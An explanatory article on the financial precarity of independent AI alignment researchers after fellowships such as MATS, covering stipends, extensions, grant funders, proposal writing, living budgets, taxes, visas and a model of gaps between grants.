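# Financial precarity of independent alignment researchers after fellowships

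## What ends when an alignment fellowship ends

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. Some alignment researchers work for frontier companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models. Others work for nonprofits, universities or government institutes. Independent researchers have no employer and live on grants, savings or side work. One common way to become independent is to finish a fellowship, which is a paid, mentored research programme that lasts about three months and ends without a guaranteed job.

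The best documented fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security), a nonprofit programme in Berkeley and London that began in late 2021. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, calls it the largest and best-known technical programme in AI safety. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, it counted 446 fellows over four years. That summer's cohort was its largest yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, and by August the programme had 631 alumni. In autumn 2026 MATS began running three cohorts a year, so a cohort now finishes every few months.

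### What a fellow receives, and what stops

MATS paid its summer 2026 fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks, or $1,250 a week. The autumn cohort ran for 10 weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, at $5,000 a month, which is the same weekly rate if a month means four weeks. MATS has raised the stipend to $6,400 a month for the cohort that starts in January 2027, and its *Frequently asked questions* gives the total as $19,200 for 12 weeks.

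Fellows pay for very little during the program, so the stipend understates what they receive. MATS provides housing in Berkeley or a housing allowance in London, lunches and dinners, a desk, and a budget for computing power, and it pays for travel. A mentor, often a researcher at a frontier AI company or a safety nonprofit, meets the fellow for at least an hour a week. A research manager, who helps keep the project moving, usually meets them weekly too and can help with grant applications. Fellows normally work 40 hours a week on their research, which leaves little time for other paid work or a serious job search.

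Most of a fellow's support stops when the main programme ends, unless they have won an extension. The stipend, free housing and meals all end in the same week, so fellows lose their income just as their living costs jump. They also lose their compute budget, which leaves some unable to run their next experiment. Roughly half of fellows come from outside the United States. Those who went to Berkeley on the J-1 visas that MATS arranges also have an immigration problem, because the United States grants that visa for a particular exchange programme.

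The fellow keeps the research, a place in the alumni network and whatever time the mentor is willing to go on giving, which varies a good deal. MATS's *Autumn 2026* reports that fellows on projects supervised by Anthropic researchers frequently receive funding and continued mentorship afterwards to finish a paper. Fellows elsewhere cannot count on this support.

MATS tells fellows to regard the stipend as a private grant from a nonprofit to an individual, on which they may owe tax in their own country. Strictly speaking, then, fellows have no job to lose. When the grant runs out, they get no notice period or severance.

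### Extensions

An extension is a further period of funded research that a fellowship offers to some of its fellows. At MATS it lasts 6 to 12 months, pays $7,680 a month and usually starts about two weeks after the main programme. That comes to about $46,000 for six months or $92,000 for twelve. MATS itself finds the money for the stipend, housing and compute. To get in, a fellow needs a strong project and the mentor's endorsement. Reviewers also score two pieces of work from the main programme, normally a research plan and a poster, without knowing whose they are (MATS, 2026).

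MATS says that about 75% of all fellows in a cohort continue to an extension. This fits the only exact count it has published, in which 75 of the 98 fellows in the summer 2025 cohort went on to a six-month extension. Its autumn 2026 advertisement promised an extension to over 80% of fellows, but MATS's other pages give roughly that figure as the acceptance rate among those who apply. The 75% figure means that about a quarter of each cohort, or some 30 people in a cohort of 120, leave after the main programme with no further money from MATS. Some will have chosen to leave because they had a job or a degree to go to.

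These terms are recent. In spring 2024 the extension lasted four months, and fellows had to raise the money themselves. According to MATS, 50 fellows applied and 36 got in, and the successful ones generally had grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and projects, or from the foundation Open Philanthropy. A later cohort, whose extension ran from April to August, also needed outside funding. Fellows in those years had to seek grants after about ten weeks. Most fellows now have to do so between nine and fifteen months after they start, when they have more finished work to show. Evidence from the earlier cohorts may therefore overstate the difficulty for people leaving today, or at least suggest that it comes sooner than it now does.

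The extension only postpones the question of what to live on. MATS surveyed fellows as the 2024 extension drew to a close and received 16 replies, mostly from people in its London office. At least 60% were worried about the shortage of safety jobs and the competition for them. Between 30% and 50% mentioned funding and stability, and most of those considering independent research had doubts about how stable it would be. These percentages come from a small sample that leaves out the fellows with the least security, since everyone in it had already won a grant and an extension. Even so, 3 of the 18 people who answered a follow-up about five months later had no paid position of any kind, which MATS considered a partial failure of its efforts to prepare fellows for leaving.

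### Four routes out

At the beginning of November, a hypothetical fellow in the autumn 2026 cohort has a month left. They have a research plan, half a set of results and a poster to present. They want to continue alignment research, preferably outside the frontier companies. An extension would postpone the choice of what to do next until 2027, so this example assumes they don't get one.

After the fellowship ends, a fellow's first constraint is runway, the number of months they can keep working on the money they have. A hypothetical fellow who has saved $6,000 and will spend $3,000 a month once they pay their own rent has a runway of two months. Fellows who do get a grant then face a funding gap when it runs out, which is the unpaid time before the next grant starts.

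Former fellows can apply for a grant and become independent researchers. For years an obvious place to apply was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a regrantor, meaning a person or fund that distributes other donors' money. From 2017 onwards it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, averaging about $42,000 each. In 2026 its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were stepping back and closing it. Its parent body, EA Funds, has opened a successor with new staff, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists the typical grant as $10,000 to $150,000.

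Fellows can look for another fellowship. LASR Labs in London pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, and the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley pays $8,400 a month for five months. Larkin cites acceptance rates of around 3–10% for the selective full-time programmes. Fellows in the autumn MATS cohort who wanted to go straight into another fellowship usually had to apply before their own had begun. Applications for the next winter round closed on 6 September at MATS, on 13 September at the ERA fellowship in Cambridge and on 20 September at LASR Labs. The Iliad Fellowship, one of the few programmes with later deadlines, is taking applications for February until 16 December.

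A salaried post outside the frontier companies would solve more of the problem. Employers include nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and university groups. Late in 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that these organisations mainly hire people who need little supervision, because they are short of senior people to supervise juniors. Someone a few months into the field would find that standard hard to meet.

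Fellows can also take a job at a frontier company, either in safety, which aims to reduce the risks of AI models, or in capabilities, which aims to make them more powerful or easier to sell. They often already know people at these companies, because many mentors work there. MATS writes that fellows in its Anthropic group often end up in long-term safety research at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI.

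### What makes a position precarious

Precarity here means income that is short-term, uncertain to be renewed, and without an employee's protections, such as paid leave, sick pay, insurance and a pension. It does not require low pay. A fellow on a twelve-month extension at $7,680 a month earns more than many postdoctoral researchers but still meets all three conditions.

In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a Residency that gives experienced researchers nearly everything an ordinary employee has except permanence. It lasts 6 to 24 months, and MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* lists a salary of $155,000 to $285,000 a year, medical and life insurance, a retirement plan and paid leave. But MATS will take at most 30 residents a year and expects them to have a substantial body of earlier work, so the Residency is out of reach for most people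 in the last month of a first fellowship.

Independent research on grants usually has all three features, which puts some people off before they try it. Marius Hobbhahn, who had just founded Apollo Research, called independent research a temporary solution for a small subset of people in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). He wrote that almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk. He also thought women were more reluctant than men, but said he had only anecdotes to support this.

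### The claim

Hobbhahn suggested that without new organisations to hire them, more people might join capability teams at existing technology companies "for lack of alternatives". He admitted at the start of his essay that he was biased, since he had an organisation of his own to justify.

A stronger version of this suggestion is that, across the training system, short grants, scarce posts and a lack of compute send fellowship alumni to the frontier companies, whatever their fellowship taught them. A fellowship may spend three months teaching the dangers of building more capable models and the reasons for studying them from outside. If this is right, that teaching has little effect on where people go, because their choice depends on rent and how long their money will last. Funders who wanted more alignment research outside the companies would then do better to pay for the years after a fellowship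 than to change what happens during one.

Financial pressure may push fellows into jobs at AI companies, but other causes could produce the same movement. Some fellows may want a company job from the day they apply. The MATS Residency lists among its intended applicants alumni "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab", which fits people the companies have not yet hired better than people pushed towards them by lack of money. Others may conclude, partly from what their mentors teach them, that the most useful safety work needs access to the newest models. Higher salaries could also attract people who had adequate grants. Counting alumni at Anthropic or OpenAI cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would need to know what fellows wanted at the end of the fellowship, which offers they had, and how many months of money they had left when they accepted one.

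Little information exists about what happens to researchers after a fellowship. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) points out that programmes can easily count applications, completed fellowships and first placements, but that later outcomes are harder to track. A reader who replied to the essay compared early careers in AI safety to gig work, and thought a survey of how funding leads to first jobs would take little effort.

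## Applying for a short-term research grant

A fellow who leaves without an extension can ask a funder to pay for the next few months of research. The grant covers a stipend and sometimes compute, travel or a desk. To get one, the fellow has to find a funder that supports individuals, write a proposal, find references, decide how much to ask for, wait for a decision and arrange to receive the money legally. The LTFF is the best guide to this process because it published its acceptance rate, its response time and some of its managers' reasoning. It is closing, so a fellow who applies in December 2026 has to apply to newer funders, and the one with the most money for individuals has a slower timetable.

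### What the LTFF paid for

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on January 2022 to April 2023, covers 327 grants totaling $12.16 million, or about $37,000 each. The managers accepted 37.4% of all applications and half of those they fully evaluated, which implies that they rejected about a quarter without a full evaluation (a "desk rejection"). Half of all applicants had an answer within 29 days.

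These rates cover everything the fund supported, including a podcast, a workshop in Japan and a prediction-market website, so they aren't the odds for someone just out of a fellowship. They may also be too high. The managers received an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, or almost 1,200 over the sixteen months, and 327 grants would be about 28% of that total. Withdrawn or undecided applications may explain the difference.

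Money ran short while applications were rising. At the end of 2022, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX removed a major source of donations, the managers raised their standard for funding. They estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. At the beginning of July 2023, the fund held $993,000, about one month's spending. By then the managers had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met the higher standard, so those applicants had to wait for the fund to find the money.

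The fund's support for an individual alignment researcher could build up over several years. Alexander Turner received $30,000 in 2020 to study when AI designs would seek power over their environment, and $30,000 in 2021 for work on avoiding side effects. In 2022 the fund added $31,500 to the stipend for Turner's twelve-month research fellowship at CHAI, a university centre in Berkeley. In 2023 it approved $220,000 for a year of Turner's research. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning and alignment, received $100,000 to cover half of a two-year stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid the other half.

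Most people leaving a first fellowship have done far less than Turner or Kosoy had by 2023, so Turner's two $30,000 grants are probably the closer comparison. The LTFF also supported newer researchers, including MATS fellows on the 2024 extension. It had given MATS $316,000 in June 2022, so for a time it funded both the training and the months after it.

### Why the managers closed it

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. The LTFF's grantmakers spent most of their time running organisations or doing research. Parikh thought this gave them better judgement, but admitted that small grants benefit from staff who can work on them full time. Other funders had begun making many technical AI safety grants, including some for people changing careers. The managers also had other projects they thought would do more good.

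Parikh's last reason was legal. The LTFF belonged to EA Funds, which is part of a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Most of its grants fitted comfortably within what CEA could do, but many of those that most excited Parikh did not. These went to individuals, companies or work close to political advocacy, took up a disproportionate amount of time and exposed CEA to legal risk. Parikh began to limit which grants to consider to suit CEA's operations. Parikh thought it was reasonable for CEA to want this, but did not want to keep doing it.

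The LTFF, the best-known fund that paid individuals, closed for several reasons, including the difficulty of paying them. Parikh called this reason a matter of preference. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, belongs to the same charity and still makes grants to individuals. CEA is trying to make the process easier.

About $3.7 million remained in the LTFF. The managers gave roughly $0.9 million to the new fund as a seed grant and kept about $2.8 million to distribute themselves among existing applicants and other projects within the LTFF's scope. They planned to send most of their share through Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform that one of them, Oliver Habryka, had founded. Lightcone waived its fees on this money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One reader of the announcement replied that a bigger problem than the fees was that many recipients would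 probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them, because the field is so small.

### Choosing a funder now

The Transformative AI Fund is the closest replacement for the LTFF. Individuals can apply at any time without an introduction, though the fund has warned that early applicants will wait longer than later ones. It has a full-time team under Lowe Lundin, who used to run AI grantmaking at another foundation, but it started with little money. Its seed grant would pay for about two dozen grants of the LTFF's average size in 2022–23, or six at the top of the new fund's usual range, so how many people it can support will depend on what else it raises. Lundin's team has promised a first quarterly report, with figures on its performance, before the end of 2026.

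Lightcone Commons has much more money to give. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, built it so that several donors could consider the same applications and share the cost. Donors in the first round included Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* announces that the first round's grants are settled.

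Some smaller rounds open and close within weeks. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026) invited applications in July from individuals without a legal entity, and Manifund, a charity that distributes other donors' money, handled the payments. The announcement lists MATS's chief executive among the people involved, so some MATS alumni may have applied to someone who already knew their work.

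The table compares these three with the LTFF. All four accept, or accepted, individuals without a charity of their own.

| Funder | Amount | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | About $37,000 on average | 29 days (median) |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually under $150,000 a grant | Rolling, with no target announced at launch |
| Lightcone Commons | $15–25 million planned for the whole first round | About two months after a deadline, with a round every three months |
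| grantmaking.ai, July 2026 | $1 million for the whole round | At most 15 days after the priority deadline |

Manifund also gives regrantors budgets to spend on projects they choose. Austin Chen, commenting on Young's (2026) question *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, explained that Manifund publishes its regrantors' names, whereas FTX's charitable fund kept them private. This lets applicants approach a regrantor who understands their research, but it also gives people a reason to court regrantors. Young had heard of groups of friends performing for regrantors, and of one regrantor who favoured people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand, and Young didn't say which programmes they came from.

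The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Tallinn largely funds, has an extra step. According to the grants directory *1,000+ Opportunities*, everyone who applies to SFF also requests a speculation grant, an early award that guarantees a place in the main round. SFF rarely considers anyone who fails to get one. Over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds, not of all those it received, had a speculation grant. The main round can be slow. Manifund once asked for up to $1.2 million, waited about five months for an answer, and received $90,000. In earlier years the wait had been closer to two or three months.

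Several other funders suit only some fellows. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has in the past paid individuals to move into new careers. Its newer call, *Project Tailwind*, is for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives, and founding one is a big step for someone three months into the field. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and compute, and gives priority to people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. The deadline was 31 October, just before the hypothetical fellow from the autumn 2026 cohort started looking.

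More money may be coming. Stan (2026) linked the next large increase in safety funding to two share listings in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, and Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since listed. But a fellow with two months of savings has to choose among the funders that are open now. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants from public sources, can help them find who has funded similar work.

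### Writing the proposal

Application forms can be short. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* has four required parts: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and the logistical details. Applicants can edit their answers after submitting, so a fellow can apply with partial results and add the rest later.

The hypothetical fellow could take most of the first answer from their research plan and poster. The second answer takes more thought, because evaluators want to know what the money would change. In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, one of the donors on Lightcone Commons, says it prefers applicants with a theory of change, meaning a concrete account of how their work would make advanced AI safer. It also considers their past work and how much difference its money would make.

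Suppose the fellow has been testing whether one AI model can catch another sabotaging a piece of software. "Monitoring is important" would be a weak theory of change. A stronger one would name the companies that could use the method, the result that would persuade them to use it, and the experiments needed to get that result in six months. The fellow can explain what difference the money would make by saying that the project will stop in February without a grant.

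The AI Risk Mitigation Fund is open to people with no AI safety experience if they show other signs of promise. But one LTFF manager observed that people generally do worse than they expect in areas where they have little experience. This is a reason for fellows to propose finishing their fellowship project before starting something unfamiliar, even if the new idea seems more exciting.

Applicants also don't have to share the evaluator's opinions. Habryka, who evaluated Turner's $220,000 grant, strongly disagreed with the direction of most of Turner's alignment research and had expected the approach to lead nowhere. He still thought the grants to Turner were probably among the LTFF's best in recent years, because the work was good and had shown him to be at least partly wrong. He could judge this because Turner had years of published work to read. A fellow with one poster and an unfinished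 paper gives a sceptical evaluator much less evidence.

### References

Evaluators who cannot judge the research themselves depend on other people's opinions. Habryka had engaged little with Kosoy's main research, which was highly technical, and had found nobody who could explain it to him simply. He recommended the grant partly because her references were good and partly because her contributions to online discussions suggested a deep understanding of alignment.

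The obvious referee for someone leaving a fellowship is their mentor. An LTFF manager has said that people who belong to the AI safety community or have recognisable credentials often take much less time to evaluate than strangers, and that when money was short, the fund moved towards grants it felt more confident about. A fellowship therefore helps its alumni get grants even if it teaches them nothing, because it introduces them to people whose word evaluators already trust. Fellows who saw little of their mentors benefit less from this.

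An application can also be more public than a fellow expects. By default, every donor and evaluator on Lightcone Commons can read it. They can ask outsiders about it and publicly reveal that the fellow applied. Someone who is also interviewing for jobs and would rather keep the application quiet can leave out sensitive details and invite evaluators to ask for them directly.

### Deciding how much to ask for

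Habryka's usual guide for LTFF stipends was industry salary minus 30%. He wanted to pay enough that talented people would not all go into industry, but not so much that the fund attracted people who only wanted a salary with little supervision. He also thought self-employed people should generally get 20–40% more, because they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration.

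For a researcher who could earn $200,000 a year in industry, taking off 30% leaves $140,000. Adding 20–40% for the costs of self-employment brings the stipend to between $168,000 and $196,000, which is close to the industry salary. The researcher would still be worse off than an employee, since the extra money pays for things an employer would otherwise provide. Habryka had doubts about the rule when he described it in 2023. He thought the fund might have to cut stipends a lot and accept losing some people to survive the next shortage.

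Few people leaving a first fellowship can expect that much. The hypothetical fellow spends $3,000 a month, so six months would cost them at least $18,000 before tax, insurance and compute. The MATS extension pays about $46,000 for the same period and also covers housing and compute. At the MATS monthly rate, the LTFF's average grant of $37,000 would have lasted just under five months. The fund sometimes paid much more for short projects. For example, it gave Solomon Sia $71,000 for six months to advise on the American regulation of prediction markets.

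Asking for the minimum is also risky, because the money may run out before the fellow has anything to show the next funder. One way around this is to give two figures, as applicants did for Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme that used the same allocation method as Lightcone Commons. They stated both a default and a maximum request. Across roughly 600 requests, the defaults totalled about $150 million and the maximums about $350 million.

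### How funders decide

At the LTFF, one manager typically investigated an application and wrote up the case for it. Lightcone Commons splits the work between more people. A screening team reads each application when it arrives. Evaluators then rank the projects they would fund and list the amount they would give to each. They can skip applications outside their expertise, and Lightcone doesn't guarantee every applicant a thorough evaluation. Donors decide how much of their money to distribute according to each evaluator's list, and they can also pick projects themselves.

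When two donors want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose the fellow asks for $60,000. A donor with an $8 million budget is willing to fund the whole project, and a donor with a $2 million budget is willing to fund it up to $30,000. They split the first $30,000 four to one, so the larger donor pays $24,000 and the smaller one $6,000. The larger donor then pays the remaining $30,000 alone. If the larger donor's limit for the project had been $40,000, the fellow would have received $40,000 and had to shorten the project or find the rest elsewhere.

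Evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors direct through them. An evaluator responsible for $1 million earns $20,000, whether the money goes to one organisation or to 25 individuals at $40,000 each. Assessing 25 individuals takes far more reading, which may put individual applicants at a disadvantage. But Lightcone Commons states on its front page that many of the most effective grants are small, and donors who agree can send their money to evaluators who look for small grants.

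The schedule is a bigger problem for the hypothetical fellow. If they apply to Lightcone at the beginning of November, they can expect a decision around 22 January and the money by late February. Their stipend stops on 4 December and their savings last two months, so they run out of money in early February. If they wait until the fellowship ends to apply, they miss the November deadline and will hear in late April, assuming Lightcone keeps to a round every three months. If they apply to the LTFF at the beginning of November, they have about an even chance of an answer before the fellowship ends.

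Lightcone lets donors give individuals a budget for direct grants, so some applicants can get money without waiting for the round. If one of these individuals gives a project $10,000 and the project is also funded in the next round, the first $10,000 from the round replenishes that individual's budget. Lightcone limited direct grants in the first round, but it hopes that in later rounds most successful applicants will get at least part of their money within one or two weeks.

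The Transformative AI Fund has made speed a priority because its team thinks people who can't get money in time may choose something safer, such as a PhD or a secure job that does less good. The team offers no figures for how often this happens, and the argument also helps it raise money.

### The odds

Other open calls have funded a much smaller share of applicants than the LTFF did. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog Astral Codex Ten's programme, which funds many kinds of project, made 42 grants from 654 applications, or about 6%. The UK-led Alignment Project, which funds alignment research, chose 60 projects from over 800 applications, or at most 7.5%. Neither figure applies directly to a fellow who wants six months' living costs, since the applicants and projects were different, but they suggest that the LTFF's 37.4% is a poor guide to what an applicant should now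 expect.

Funders also reject good proposals. Astral Codex Ten turned down some ideas it considered great because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth, had a complicated conflict of interest or had run out of money. At Lightspeed Grants, an evaluator found $15–20 million worth of projects that met the usual standard for LTFF and SFF grants, but expected the round to distribute only $5–10 million. A rejection from a round like that is weak evidence about the quality of a fellow's research.

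Applying to several funders improves a fellow's chances less than it would if the funders decided independently, because many of the same people are involved. Three independent 7% chances would give a fellow about a 20% chance of at least one grant. Lightcone imports applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the LTFF, and former LTFF managers take part in its rounds. Sharing applications saves applicants work and puts their proposals before more donors, but a proposal that fails to persuade a few people may be rejected by several funders at once.

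### Receiving the money

Fellows may have to wait for their money after a grant is approved. When Bergal and colleagues published their report in 2023, the LTFF had approved Turner's $220,000 but had not yet paid it. Lightcone tells applicants to expect payment within a month of the decision, although it allows donors two months to send the money. The final checks can take longer for people outside the United States.

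Paying a researcher who works alone is harder than paying a registered charity. Donors who give through a charity have to make sure that the money supports charitable work, and a registered charity has already met that test. A fiscal sponsor can deal with this. It is a charity that receives the grant on the researcher's behalf, checks that the work qualifies and passes the money on.

Lightcone judges whether an individual's project is charitable and, if it is, provides the fiscal sponsorship itself. If it isn't, the applicant can still receive money from donors who aren't restricted to charitable grants, under a contract with a separate Lightcone company. Donors pay Lightcone's fees on top of the grant, so the fees don't reduce what the researcher receives.

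Some funders ask grantees to report publicly. All grantees in the July grantmaking.ai round had to publish a brief update each quarter until their project ended. The LTFF, by contrast, left 52 grantees out of its public report for 2022–23 at their request. Lightcone Commons lets donors publish the grants they make.

Where the fellow lives can matter more than any of this. Lightcone accepts applications from every country, but warns that sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible. A fellow who goes home to India when their American visa ends would probably be unable to collect a Lightcone grant, even if the donors thought highly of the research.

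## Living on one grant after another

An independent researcher who wins a first grant, often for six or twelve months, has to make it last and then win another. Whether anyone can live like this for years depends on the size of the grants and the length of the gaps between them.

### A year's budget

The table gives estimates of how much money a single 25-year-old renting a one-bedroom flat would need for a year from January 2027. It compares Berkeley with Fresno, a cheaper Californian city about three hours' drive away.

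| Yearly cost | Berkeley | Fresno |
|---|---|---|
| Rent and utilities | $28,600 | $16,300 |
| Food, transport and other living costs | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Health insurance | $7,400 | $5,900 |
| Pension saving | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Workspace | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Reserve | $13,500 | $10,000 |
| Self-employment tax | $14,000 | $10,200 |
| Federal and state income tax | $11,600 | $5,800 |
| **Grant needed** | **$102,700** | **$75,800** |

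The rents are federal estimates for 2026, which PlainRent's *Alameda County* republishes. A flat slightly cheaper than the typical one rents for $2,385 a month in Berkeley's county and $1,355 in Fresno's. In both cities, the assumed monthly amounts are $1,500 for living costs, $500 for pension saving and $300 for workspace. The reserve would pay for three months of rent, living costs and insurance.

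*Qualified Health Plan 2026 Regional Rates by County* (Covered California, 2025) lists preliminary premiums from the state's marketplace for people who buy their own health insurance. For a 25-year-old, the second-cheapest mid-range plan cost $571 a month in Berkeley's county and $439 in Fresno's. Covered California (2026) expects premiums to rise in 2027 by an average of 8.4% in Berkeley's area and 11.8% in Fresno's, which would bring these to about $619 and $491. A 40-year-old in Berkeley would have paid $727 before the increase. Some researchers under 26 can avoid the cost by staying on a parent's plan.

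Subsidies now help less because Congress let the enhanced federal tax credits expire at the end of 2025. Federal help stops at four times the poverty line, or $63,840 for a single person's 2027 coverage. The Berkeley researcher's taxable income would be too high to qualify, and the Fresno researcher would get little. To claim the credit, people also have to predict their annual income, which is difficult if they don't know whether their grant will be renewed. Covered California says recent federal changes have made this harder for gig workers.

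Self-employed people pay the full taxes that fund Social Security and Medicare, the federal pension and old-age health schemes. Employees split these taxes equally with their employers. The IRS's *Self-employment tax (Social Security and Medicare taxes)* gives the combined rate as 15.3% (12.4% for Social Security and 2.9% for Medicare). The tax applies to 92.35% of profit. The Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations* puts the 2026 earnings ceiling for the Social Security part at $184,500, far above either budget. Researchers can deduct their health insurance and half of this tax when they work out their income tax. They may also have to send the government estimated payments every quarter and keep money aside for them.

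The income tax line is a rough estimate from current tax bands. It leaves out a deduction for small-business income that could save the Berkeley researcher up to about $2,700. It also assumes that the grant counts as self-employment income, but whether it does depends on the grant's terms and the country. For example, one LTFF grantee in Brazil got a tax lawyer's opinion that the grant was exempt.

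An employer would normally pay for the Berkeley researcher's insurance, workspace and half of the self-employment tax, which together come to about $18,000. The $102,700 grant is therefore worth about as much as a salary of roughly $85,000 with those benefits. The grant is 21% larger than that salary, near the bottom of Habryka's 20–40% range for self-employed people. If the employer also paid the $6,000 into a pension, the difference would be about 30%.

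These budgets are not extravagant. Without the pension, workspace and reserve, the Berkeley researcher spends $54,000 a year after tax. MIT's Living Wage Calculator, which estimates the cost of basic needs, gives $61,844 after tax for a single adult in Manhattan, or $79,469 before tax. The Pennsylvania State Data Center (2024) used the same calculator to estimate a statewide figure of $45,661 before tax. The calculator assumes the person is an employee, so a self-employed researcher would need more in either place.

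The LTFF's average grant of about $37,000 in 2022–23 would last just over four months on the Berkeley budget and almost six on the Fresno one. The hypothetical fellow spends less, at $3,000 a month. That is possible in Berkeley if they share a two-bedroom flat, paying $1,456 a month for their half, and if the budget excludes tax, insurance and pension contributions. Going without a pension would be harder if they lived this way for ten years rather than one.

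Visa rules prevent some people from doing independent research even with a full grant. Someone on an American H-1B visa may work only for an employer that has sponsored them, so they can't resign to do self-employed research. If the job ends, they usually have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. Britain's Skilled Worker visa also depends on a sponsoring employer, although its Global Talent visa allows self-employment. A nonprofit could hire the researcher and sponsor a new visa, but the researcher would then need to find an employer as well as a funder.

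### How long the gaps last

Suppose a funder takes *D* months to decide, and each application succeeds with probability *a*. A researcher first applies *D* months before their money runs out, so they hear back just as it ends. If the application succeeds, they have no gap in funding. Otherwise, they reapply immediately and wait another *D* months without pay, repeating this until an application succeeds.

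On average, it takes 1/*a* applications to get one success. One of those is the success itself, so the average number of rejections is 1/*a* − 1. Each rejection costs *D* unpaid months, which makes the expected gap *D*(1/*a* − 1). If every grant lasts *L* months, then over a long career the researcher has funding for this share of the time:

*L* / (*L* + *D*(1/*a* − 1))

| Grant length | Decision time | Chance of success | Expected gap | Time with funding |
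|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month | 50% | 1 month | 86% |
| 12 months | 1 month | 50% | 1 month | 92% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 37.4% | 5 months | 54% |
| 12 months | 3 months | 37.4% | 5 months | 70% |

The LTFF took roughly one month to make decisions in its better years. The slower cases combine the LTFF's 2022–23 acceptance rate with a wait of about three months, as at Lightcone Commons. No single funder has published that combination of figures, so these cases illustrate the problem but don't predict anyone's career. Longer grants help most when decisions are slow, because researchers have to wait for them half as often.

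Gaps between grants vary widely. If each decision takes three months and each application has a 37.4% chance of success, 37% of researchers would have no gap, while 39% would go unpaid for at least six months and about a quarter for at least nine. A laid-off American employee can usually claim unemployment benefits, but a self-employed researcher whose grant has ended generally can't.

The reserve in the budget above would often be too small. Someone on a six-month grant would have time to save only half of it, enough for six weeks. Even a full three-month reserve would last only 61% of researchers until their next grant.

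Applying earlier works better if the grant is long enough. A researcher on a twelve-month grant could apply six months before it ends, and again three months later if the first attempt failed. Their expected gap between grants would fall from five months to just over three, and they would have funding 79% of the time. On a six-month grant, the same plan would mean applying for the next grant on the day the current one began, before they had any new work to show.

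The formula assumes that the funder pays as soon as it approves a grant. If payment took another month, the researcher on six-month grants would have funding only half the time. The formula also assumes that the researcher reapplies immediately, which is impossible when a funder has fixed rounds and the next deadline is weeks away.

The calculation's least realistic assumption is that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. If half of researchers had a 60% chance each time and the other half about 15%, the average would still be 37.4%. But the stronger half would wait two months on average and the weaker half about seventeen, so the average gap would be nearly ten months instead of the five implied by a single acceptance rate. Many people in the weaker half would give up long before seventeen months.

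People who have done good work on a grant may well be in the stronger group, because they have results, a referee who has seen them work, and a funder who knows whether they did what they promised. If they had a 70% chance of renewal, they would be funded 82% of the time with six-month grants and three-month decisions. The LTFF's repeated support for Alexander Turner shows that a funder can keep funding someone for years. Another grantee reported that renewals had so far come well before the previous grant ran out.

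Winning a first grant doesn't necessarily make a second one likely, because some funders make first grants to find out whether someone is suited to research at all. If they expect one in five of these people to excel, they may reasonably turn down most of the others when they apply again.

### When payments stop

Sometimes a delay affects every applicant at once. In 2025 EA Funds was merging with CEA, which was separating from a larger charity called Effective Ventures. For operational reasons connected with the separation, EA Funds paused final checks and payments from 1 June to 31 July. Anyone who applied after 9 May would have to wait until at least 1 August for EA Funds to process their grant.

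Before the pause, the fund managers gave priority to promising and urgent requests, and they asked applicants to explain any deadline they faced. They continued to read applications during the pause. People whose grants the managers had recommended by 1 June could still get their money before August if they completed the final checks by 10 June.

A researcher whose grant ended on 30 June and who applied for the next one on 10 May would have allowed seven weeks for a decision, when the LTFF's earlier median was 29 days. The pause would still have left them unpaid for at least a month. They might not have been able to find out when to expect the money. When one applicant asked how likely they were to hear by mid-August, a staff member said they couldn't give a probability because it depended on how much work the team could handle. Another applicant had received a recommendation on 31 May and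 sent in the documents on 2 June, but still had to ask whether payment would come during the pause.

A funder's shortage of money can cause the same kind of delay with less warning. *Shutting down AI Safety Support* describes how an organisation that helped people enter the field ran out of funds while waiting for a decision from the LTFF. By then its organiser was burnt out and no longer wanted to run it, even with full funding. A few days after announcing the closure, the organiser learned that the LTFF had delayed the decision because it was short of money. The fund would already have rejected an application below its normal standard, so the delay suggested that this one had met it, but the organiser had no way to know that while waiting.

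The organiser asked for better communication more than for faster decisions. A researcher who hears "we like this but can't pay for it yet" can look for temporary work or approach another funder, while one who hears nothing has to guess whether to keep waiting.

### Two researchers, two outcomes

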